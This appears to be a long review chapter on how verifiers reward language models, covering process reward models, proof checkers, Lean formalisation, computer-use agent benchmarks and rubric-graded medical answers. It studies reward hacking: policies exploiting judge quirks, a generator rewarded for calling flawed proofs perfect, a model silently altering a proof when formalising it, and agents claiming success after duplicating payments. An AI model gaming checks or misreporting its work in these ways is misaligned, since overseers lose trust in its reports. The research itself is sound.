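A process reward model, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it, estimates the probability that each step is correct,

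$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t),$$

where $q$ is the question, $x_t$ is the step and $x_{1:t-1}$ are the steps before it. A good process reward model would give a low score to striking out the sixes, although the answer is right. It can also tell solutions apart when all of them reach the same answer and outcome reward gives no signal.

The best-known early evidence is Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). In one experiment, they trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of labels: a larger reward model's verdict on each step, that model's verdict on the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Step labels did best at every amount of data. The larger model's whole-solution verdicts also clearly beat the final-answer check, although both give one label per solution. So part of the benefit came from rejecting solutions that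 reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the rest from locating the error. Lightman and colleagues caution that the MATH problem set they used probably exaggerates how often such solutions occur. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that process reward models reached 78.2 percent accuracy on MATH's test problems.

People's labels for individual steps are expensive, and a process reward model trained on them is still a learned evaluator. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that scoring steps with such models brings back the weakness that was removed by using programs to check answers. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns that policies optimised directly on step scores can exploit quirks of the scoring model without reasoning any better.

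How training combines step scores can also create a loophole. Adding the scores rewards extra steps that are trivially true, while multiplying them rewards having fewer steps. Five doubtful steps that score 0.8 each multiply to 0.33, so a policy does better by compressing them into one vague step that scores 0.6. Difficulty is another problem. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models usually do poorly on problems harder than those in two standard sets, and a policy will need harder problems as it improves.

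A program can replace the learned score wherever a step has a fixed form. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks each step against a declared type, which specifies the kind of input the step takes and the kind of output it must give. This check needs no labels and can verify a step's structure completely, but a step that passes can still be the wrong one to take.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned checker without step labels. It trains a model to judge whether a solution's outcome is correct and bases the reward only on that verdict. The reasoning is that a model that checks the steps carefully will reach the right verdict more often, so training should also strengthen step checking. This assumes that the model can't reach the right verdict some other way, but DeepSeek's researchers found that a proof checker could.

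### DeepSeek's proof checker and its own checker

Shao and colleagues wanted a verifier that could read a proof in ordinary language and find its faults without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier then learned to write an analysis that lists a proof's problems and ends with a score. Its reward for a predicted score $s'$ when the expert gave $s$ was

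$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that the analysis followed the required format.

This reward depends only on the verifier's final answer, so it has the same gap as final-answer reward for solutions. When a proof really was flawed, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore had experts grade the analyses themselves, and trained a meta-verifier on these grades to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

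$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score now earns little reward if the analysis includes an invented flaw. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and its scores were also part of the verifier's training reward, so some of the improvement could be over-optimisation.

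The proof generator writes a proof $Y$ and then its own analysis $Z$ of that proof. Its reward, when the format is right, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z),$$

where $R_Y = s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself. The table works this out for cases in which the self-analysis gets full marks from the meta-verifier.

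| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator earns more by admitting a failure than by denying it, and more still by fixing the proof. But the reward uses the verifier's score as a substitute for the truth. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, so that $s$ is 1, a generator that reports the flaw and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect can earn 1. The reward therefore trains the generator to claim that a proof is perfect when the verifier misses its flaws.

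To reduce blind spots, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any problems it reported. A proof was labelled with the lowest score if enough confirmed analyses agreed on it, and with a 1 if no analysis found a real problem. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. Repetition helps a lot with flaws that the verifier catches only some of the time, but not with flaws it never recognises. If a single reading finds a flaw 10 percent of the time, 64 independent readings find it at least once 99.9 percent of the time.

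The strongest results come from contests that experts graded. With a large search that started from 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and part of another. DeepSeek's experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems, where it beat Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on another 91 problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs. This is much weaker evidence because the comparison favours a model trained to satisfy that verifier.

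Experts can grade a contest proof because the problem has a known solution, but they have nothing to compare with on open research questions. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs as code. A program checks that each step follows from the axioms and results already proved. A writer can leave a gap only by marking it with the keyword `sorry` or by adding an axiom, and a grader can search the code for both. A policy can't get a false proof past this check by writing persuasively, so Lean is an unusually good source of reward. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of six problems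 at the 2025 Olympiad.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Suppose a formal theorem about whole numbers accidentally assumes that $n$ is both even and odd. No number meets that condition, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. If the policy writes its own statements, it can earn reward by writing ones that are easier to prove than the intended theorem. A developer can prevent this by having people write the statements and leaving only the proofs to the policy. That is manageable for a contest problem, but in research a single statement may rest on pages of definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the theorem means.

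Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with the school-level theorem that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. GPT-6 Astra received a false proof that factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$, whereas $p(0)$ is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

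They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the claimed proof shows that the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version. One estimate in the paper bounds $m$ derivatives of a solution by $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs $m+5$. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. In another estimate, the Lean bound depends on a quantity that isn't in the paper's bound.

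Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem. It still matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, because the Lean check doesn't verify the argument they are reading. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about the worst case over all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

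### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and someone has to read the argument to check the rest. The manuscripts are finished output, not training data, but anyone who wanted to reward research-level proofs would also have to choose between Lean and human readers.

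Errors came to light within a day of OpenAI releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct theorem statements. Lean would catch a sign error like this if the formal proof followed the written one. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

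The number of failed attempts also matters in judging the unformalised results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so most attempts produced nothing that OpenAI published. Suppose the model wrote a plausible but wrong proof for 3,600 of them, and OpenAI's checks missed 2 percent of those. The collection would then contain 72 wrong results. The same effect left so many wrong programs among those that passed the tests on hard contest problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. He expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones.

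By the end of November, independent checkers had covered only a small part of the collection, partly because many of the texts are hard to read. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of them AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reported that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof wouldn't have helped him, because Lean doesn't check whether a person can follow an argument.

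Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or whether its writer has credited others. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every result came with a Lean proof. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. Rewarding a model only for proofs that Lean accepts would give it no incentive to cite anyone or explain anything.

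Later in October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, so for now nobody outside can check the argument or the statement it is supposed to prove.

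## Computer-use agents judged by the end state

A task for a computer-use agent ends with a change in an application, such as a restaurant booking, a sent payment or a filed form. The agent may take hundreds of steps, by clicking and typing or by calling the application's programming interface (API). Benchmark designers often ignore the steps and have a program inspect the application afterwards. *ComponentBench* (2026) includes a task in which the agent must filter a table of invoices to show late payments in euros. The program checks that both filters are set on the Invoices table, rather than on the Orders or Payouts table beside it, and that the agent pressed Apply.

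A check that the requested change happened accepts any route to that result and gives no credit for claiming success. Computer scientists call that requirement the postcondition. The frame condition, that nothing else changed, needs its own check. Without one, an agent that pays a bill twice would pass, because the requested payment exists.

### A fourth payment request

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested the verifiers, or checking programs, of two benchmarks that developers also use for reward training. AppWorld simulates everyday apps that agents operate through APIs. In WorkArena, agents fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business application. Abrich took runs that did the task correctly, made one edit to each and replayed them. Before the verifier returned its result, a separate check of the stored data tested for the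 edit's effect.

One AppWorld task is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received it twice, and the run still passed all four tests. The tests check which tables changed, confirm that older requests are intact, and match each new request to a share that someone owes. But they index the new requests by receiver, so the duplicate shares an entry with the original and isn't counted.

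| Edit to a correct run | Runs | Rejected | Passed, no harm confirmed | Passed, harm confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: work missing or wrong | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| AppWorld: last action repeated | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| WorkArena: work missing or wrong | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| WorkArena: extra field filled in | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The rows for missing or wrong work are the controls, and both verifiers handled them correctly. The nine WorkArena passes were harmless because the field the agent didn't fill in already had the right value by default. Both verifiers rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with a different amount or recipient. In the 33 AppWorld passes, repeating the action added no record, as when an agent likes a song it has already liked. The six harmful passes came from three variants each of the payment task and a task that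 adds songs to a queue.

WorkArena's designers had anticipated extra changes. A script in the page watches every field outside the task and sets a flag if one changes, and the verifier gives zero reward if it finds the flag set. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before a verifier called after submission can read it. When Abrich ran the verifier after every field instead, it caught all 12 extra fields filled in first and all four drop-down menus filled in last. It still gave full reward to all eight runs that ended with an extra text field or a link to another record. According to Abrich, the browser reports such a change only when the user leaves the field, which in these runs happened on the click that submitted the form.

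These counts aren't error rates. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, and 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons could not be completed. Abrich also runs a company whose software includes tools for checking automated actions. But another study that Abrich cites found a similar pattern in three benchmarks, whose verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes to final states and missed ten, all outside the task.

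### What the duplicate earns

Three published training methods use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the three payment variants. CANOPY gives a reward of 1 when every test passes. Entropy-Preserving RL gives the fraction of tests passed, and ProCredit adds a bonus for progress to the all-tests reward. If a run passes $k$ of $n$ tests, the two basic forms are

$$R_{\text{all}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k=n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{frac}} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

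The correct run and the duplicate both pass all four tests, so both get a reward of 1 under either formula. ProCredit also rewards them equally because it uses only the test verdicts.

Abrich repaired the payment task by adding an assertion that requires exactly one new request for each coworker who owes money. A similar assertion counts the songs in the other task. Together, the two assertions rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

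The repair's effect on training depends on the reward formula. Suppose the assertion counts as a fifth test and training compares four runs with one another, as in group-relative scoring. One run is correct, one sends the duplicate, and two send too few requests and pass only two of the original tests.

| Run | Advantage with the original tests | After the repair, all-or-nothing reward | After the repair, fractional reward |
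|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.73 | +1.35 |
| Duplicate | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Too few requests (each of two) | −1 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

With the fractional reward, the duplicate still earns 0.8, above the group's average of 0.65, so training continues to reinforce it. A designer could avoid this and still give partial credit by making the count a condition for any reward.

The repair also covers only one kind of extra change. Abrich ran the new assertions on 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests, and all 13 passed again. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music that nobody asked for, which both versions of the tests accept.

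### Why an agent repeats an action

Nobody has yet trained a policy to see whether it learns to exploit these gaps. The duplicate earns no more than the correct run, so the reward alone does not favor it. But agents do repeat such requests. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request made the same call twice, and six of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed their tests, most of them only for reasons other than the repeated call.

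One cause is uncertainty about whether an action worked. If a payment times out, the service may or may not have processed it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulated such faults in 25,930 attempts by agents using nine models. When the agent could look up what had happened, frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of attempts. When the first request was still on its way, they found no trace of it, tried again and created a duplicate in 56 percent of attempts.

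Training with a verifier that overlooks duplicates would make this worse. If half of all timed-out payments never went through, an agent that always retries passes every time, while one that never retries passes half the time. Checking first whether the payment went through also passes when the agent can see the result, but it takes an extra step and earns no more reward than retrying.

Stricter checks can cause the same problem. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lets a check of an action return "unknown" as well as true or false, because some systems take time to display a change. A check that treats a delay as a failure may trigger a needless retry.

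Much of the remedy is outside the reward. A service can accept an idempotency key, a label that makes it carry out a request only once, however often the request arrives. When Li offered keys for every action, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The agents' reports would not have revealed the problem, because they claimed success in 90 percent of the attempts that produced a duplicate. These agents may not have detected that anything was wrong, unlike the installer that discarded its error messages.

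Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem if the service accepts no key and sets no limit on how late a request may arrive. An agent that always completes the task when its first request is lost must sometimes do the task twice when that request is late. A reward based only on the end state would penalise the agent whether it left the task undone or did it twice.

### Separate scores for the work and the result

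Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, deal with circumstances beyond the agent's control by giving two scores. Their Universal Verifier is a model judge for tasks on websites, which reads the agent's actions and screenshots instead of a database. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

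$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of rubric criteria that turned out to apply.

In one task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or report that there was no such flight. It earned 2 of 2 points for searching, 7 of 7 for establishing that flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was therefore 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the price criterion would not have applied, and the same work would have scored 9/9.

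The process and outcome scores differ when something blocks the agent. An agent that finds the right product but reports that it has no password for the login page can earn full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no product. Training on the outcome alone would treat this agent like one that chose the wrong product, while training on the process score alone would reward reporting an obstacle well as much as making the purchase. The verifier reduces the incentive to stop at an obstacle by deducting points when an agent gives up after one failed attempt.

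The verifier checks separately for changes the user didn't request. It writes its rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run, so the rubric can't cover everything an agent might do. In one case, the user asked for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. A change like this normally makes the outcome a failure but takes away only part of the process score, depending on how serious it is.

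Rosset and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the results for outcomes.

| Runs and human labels | Kappa | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 runs labelled in-house | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| 106 runs, outside labels given after seeing the verifier's verdict | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
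| The same 106 runs, labels given before seeing it | 0.39 | 5% | 62% |

On the in-house runs, two older model judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, accepted 45 and 22 percent of failed runs as successes. Giving them the Universal Verifier's underlying model reduced these rates to 10 and 7 percent, but they then rejected 44 and 57 percent of successful runs. The Universal Verifier's design therefore accounts for much of its advantage. But its developers tuned it on the same 140 runs, which probably inflates its measured performance.

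The paper claims that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. For outcomes, this claim relies on labels that people gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. Before they read it, their agreement was 0.57 with each other and only 0.39 with the verifier. The claim holds better for process scores, where their agreement was 0.36 to 0.45 with each other and 0.43 with the verifier.

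People changed 34 outcome judgments after seeing the verdict, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were real corrections. For example, one person had agreed that an agent found the cheapest suitable Porsche until the verdict showed that there was a cheaper one in the search results. But the study didn't test how often people would defer to a wrong verdict, so the true agreement probably lies between the two figures.

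The verifier wrongly rejects a lot of good work, which then gets no reward. It also takes a lot of compute. Checking a typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 calls to a language model.

### A verifier that looks for itself

Screenshots may not show whether the agent saved a file or changed a setting on a page it never opened. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a verifier that can look for missing evidence. One model, the Judge, lists what must be true if the task succeeded and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It can send the unresolved items to a second model, the Probe, which operates the application to check them. If the task was to add notes to every slide, the Judge can ask the Probe to look for a slide without notes, since one is enough to establish failure.

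The Judge learned from this reward schedule, which treats a benchmark's own checking program as the truth.

| Judge's final verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the Judge would be right with probability $p$ from the screenshots and $q$ after probing. Its expected reward is $1.7p - 0.7$ without probing and $q - 0.3$ with it, so probing pays when

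$$q > 1.7p - 0.4.$$

A Judge with a 74 percent chance of being right should probe only if probing would raise that chance above 86 percent. If the chance is already above about 82 percent, even a probe that always settles the matter isn't worth requesting. Below 57 percent, probing increases the expected reward even if it reveals nothing, because a wrong verdict loses less reward after a probe. An unresolved verdict always receives the lowest reward, so the Judge also learns to guess when it lacks enough evidence to decide.

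The next table shows how often verdicts matched those of the benchmarks' programs. The trained Judge has 4 billion parameters and learned only from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 4B model, untrained | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% |
| VeriCUA, 4B | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% |

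Without probing, the trained Judge's agreement on OSWorld fell to 74.09 percent, so much of its accuracy there came from evidence missing from the screenshots. Wang and colleagues conclude that a verifier's strategy matters more than its size. But GPT-5.4 did almost as well on OSWorld without training, and the trained Judge's advantage was mainly lower cost. On web tasks, more than a third of the trained Judge's verdicts were still wrong.

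Wang and colleagues then used VeriCUA to reward a small agent. The share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.93 to 47.14 percent, a gain of nine tasks out of 280. On 74 multi-application tasks not used in training, it solved 17, up from 13. The untrained Judge produced about half of each gain. These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

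During that training, the Judge probed in only 4.28 percent of cases. Nearly every reward therefore still depended on recorded screenshots, so a policy could learn errors that screenshots don't show. VeriCUA also does little about extra changes, because its instructions limit the Judge to criteria derived from the user's task. The Judge also learns to agree with the benchmark's program, so it could learn to accept duplicates if that program did.

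Another verifier reads the saved data directly. In *StateAct* (2026), an independent model gets the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's plan or explanation. It must find the file or database that the task refers to, and it rejects evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created. The agent therefore can't persuade the verifier with a good account of its work, but the method requires access that a public website wouldn't give.

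### Allowing no other changes

A designer can protect against extra changes by listing what must stay the same. *Task-State Governance* (2026) does this by comparing a specified set of fields in fresh screenshots. The list covers only what the designer thought to include, and it has to grow as agents get more tools that can affect one another.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) reverse the rule. They run agents on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar and compare the whole database before and after each run. A run fails unless every difference either matches a change the task calls for or involves only a field they have chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If the expected number of payment requests were specified, this rule would reject the fourth one. It would also catch the unwanted music, which nobody had thought to forbid, if the database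 recorded what was playing.

The rule works well for small, definite tasks, including those that allow some choice. If a meeting may take place at any time when two people are free, the check can accept any of those times. The rule is harder to apply when a task has many legitimate side effects. Booking a trip can produce confirmation emails, calendar entries, loyalty points and fewer available seats. Installing a program can change thousands of files, and two correct installations may change different ones. If the designer leaves a legitimate change off the permitted list, the verifier rejects good work. Ignoring whole tables or folders avoids this but lets harmful changes there go unnoticed. A general penalty on change has the same drawback here as in the recommender.

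Pysklo and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by leaving notifications, analytics and caching out of their replicas, on the grounds that agents can't see them. But the coworker who received two payment requests also received two notifications and would have noticed both.

Comparing the start state with the end state also misses harmful changes that the agent later reverses. An agent that makes a private folder public for ten minutes and then restores the setting may leave no difference between the two states. Li's benchmark handles such cases by recording every action that took effect, so a customer the agent charged twice and then refunded still counts as charged twice.

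For tasks with many side effects, a program could list the changes that the task doesn't explain, and a model judge could decide which ones matter. Judges are poor at finding such changes unaided: in a test that Abrich cites, the best judge recognised only 24.1 percent of 232 runs with harmful side effects. Judging a short list of changes should be easier than finding them in a long recording, but the program would still need complete before-and-after data, which only a replica or a cooperative application can supply.

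## Medical and scientific answers graded by rubric

Developers also use rubrics, which are short lists of questions, to grade open-ended answers in medicine and science. A program can't grade advice to a patient by matching it to a stored answer, because good advice can take many forms and has to be accurate, complete, safe and clear. A rubric turns these requirements into criteria that a model judge can check one at a time. The reward can still be wrong if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric omits something important.

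### From criteria to a reward

A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The table shows a rubric for this question and two answers that each meet two of its three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that taking both raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 | Met | Met |
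| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | 0.3 | Not met | Met |

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for an answer $\hat y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,\hat y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Answer A earns 1.7/2.0, or 0.85, and answer B earns 1.0/2.0, or 0.5. With equal weights both would earn 2/3, although answer B never mentions the danger.

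Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained models on an overall score from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric or reference answer. The best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher than these comparison models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

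In that best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, weighing the criteria itself instead of using the weighted sum. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31 percent gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice test is better evidence of real improvement.

A smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training on the judge's unaided score gave a HealthBench score of 23.9 percent. This rose to 31.7 percent when the judge saw a reference answer, and to 32.0 percent when it instead used a rubric written without one. A rubric based on a reference answer gave the highest score, 35.9 percent, about the same as the 34.8 percent from the physicians' rubrics.

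### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

A stricter designer could use all-or-nothing scoring, as in the payment-request example, which would give answers A and B nothing. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* that this makes training difficult because passes become extremely rare as criteria are added. If a policy meets each of ten criteria half the time, independently, one answer in 1,024 passes. A group of 16 answers then has less than a 2 percent chance of including a pass. Without one, group-relative training has nothing to learn from, whereas partial credit would still rank the 16 answers.

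Partial credit rewards incomplete answers, and whether this is a mistake depends on the task. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3, although it has failed to follow the instructions. In the warfarin example, answer A is incomplete but useful, while answer B could lead to harm. A designer could make the warning about bleeding a condition for any reward, as with the count of payment requests.

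Checking criteria separately can also make the reward less noisy. Dash and colleagues measured this on instructions that a program can check exactly. When GPT-OSS-20B gave one verdict on the whole answer, it accepted 48 percent of correct answers and 34 percent of faulty ones. When it checked one requirement at a time, it marked as met 87 percent of the requirements the answer met and 28 percent of those it didn't.

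By these figures, a complete answer to a three-part request would earn 0.87 on average, and an answer that met two parts would earn 0.68. The incomplete answer's score is generous, but the difference of about 0.20 is still larger than the 0.14 between correct and faulty answers under a single verdict, and group-relative training depends on such differences. The comparison assumes that a single verdict would score near misses no higher on average than other faulty answers.

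Training with checklists raised a model's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9 to 84.2 percent, while training with single verdicts raised it to 80.8 percent. The advantage disappeared with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, where checklists reached 85.0 percent and single verdicts 85.6 percent. Dash and colleagues didn't test an all-or-nothing score on the same checklists, so their experiment is stronger evidence for separate criteria than for partial credit.

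### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, on medical or science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts never affected training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 percent in both fields.

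Their main measure compares checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) 25 training steps apart. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ of prompt $i$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}},$$

the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects.

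| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, most of the new credit the weak judge gave at the end of training was for criteria that the answers hadn't met. Larger policies had the same problem. In medical runs, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

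The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the policy doesn't exploit the judge more. Suppose 61 of 100 new credits are right early in training and 39 are wrong. If the right ones later fall to 21 because the policy has already learned the easy criteria, and the wrong ones stay at 39, the wrong share rises from 39 to 65 percent. Some wrong credits would appear even without learning, since an unreliable judge can change its verdict between two similar answers.

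Other measurements do show that training with the weak judge eventually did harm. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the medical answers kept rising, but the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the weak-judge model peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The strong-judge model peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Both models still ended well above the starting score of 0.214, so even training with the weak judge improved the model overall.

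The remaining disagreement with the strong judge is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields, and the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Even the panel's unanimous rejections were no more accurate by this measure. So when the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credited, the panel may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports calling it the weaker judge. But the expert labels came from other rubrics and from older models' answers, so they are only a rough guide to accuracy in these runs.

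### Where judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. One language model described why each error happened, and another sorted the descriptions. The examples in the table apply their three categories to the warfarin question.

| Judging error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a warning and a safer painkiller, and the answer gives only the warning |
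| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires the risk of bleeding, and the answer says only to be careful |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion requires the risk of bleeding, and the answer says ibuprofen can cause nausea |

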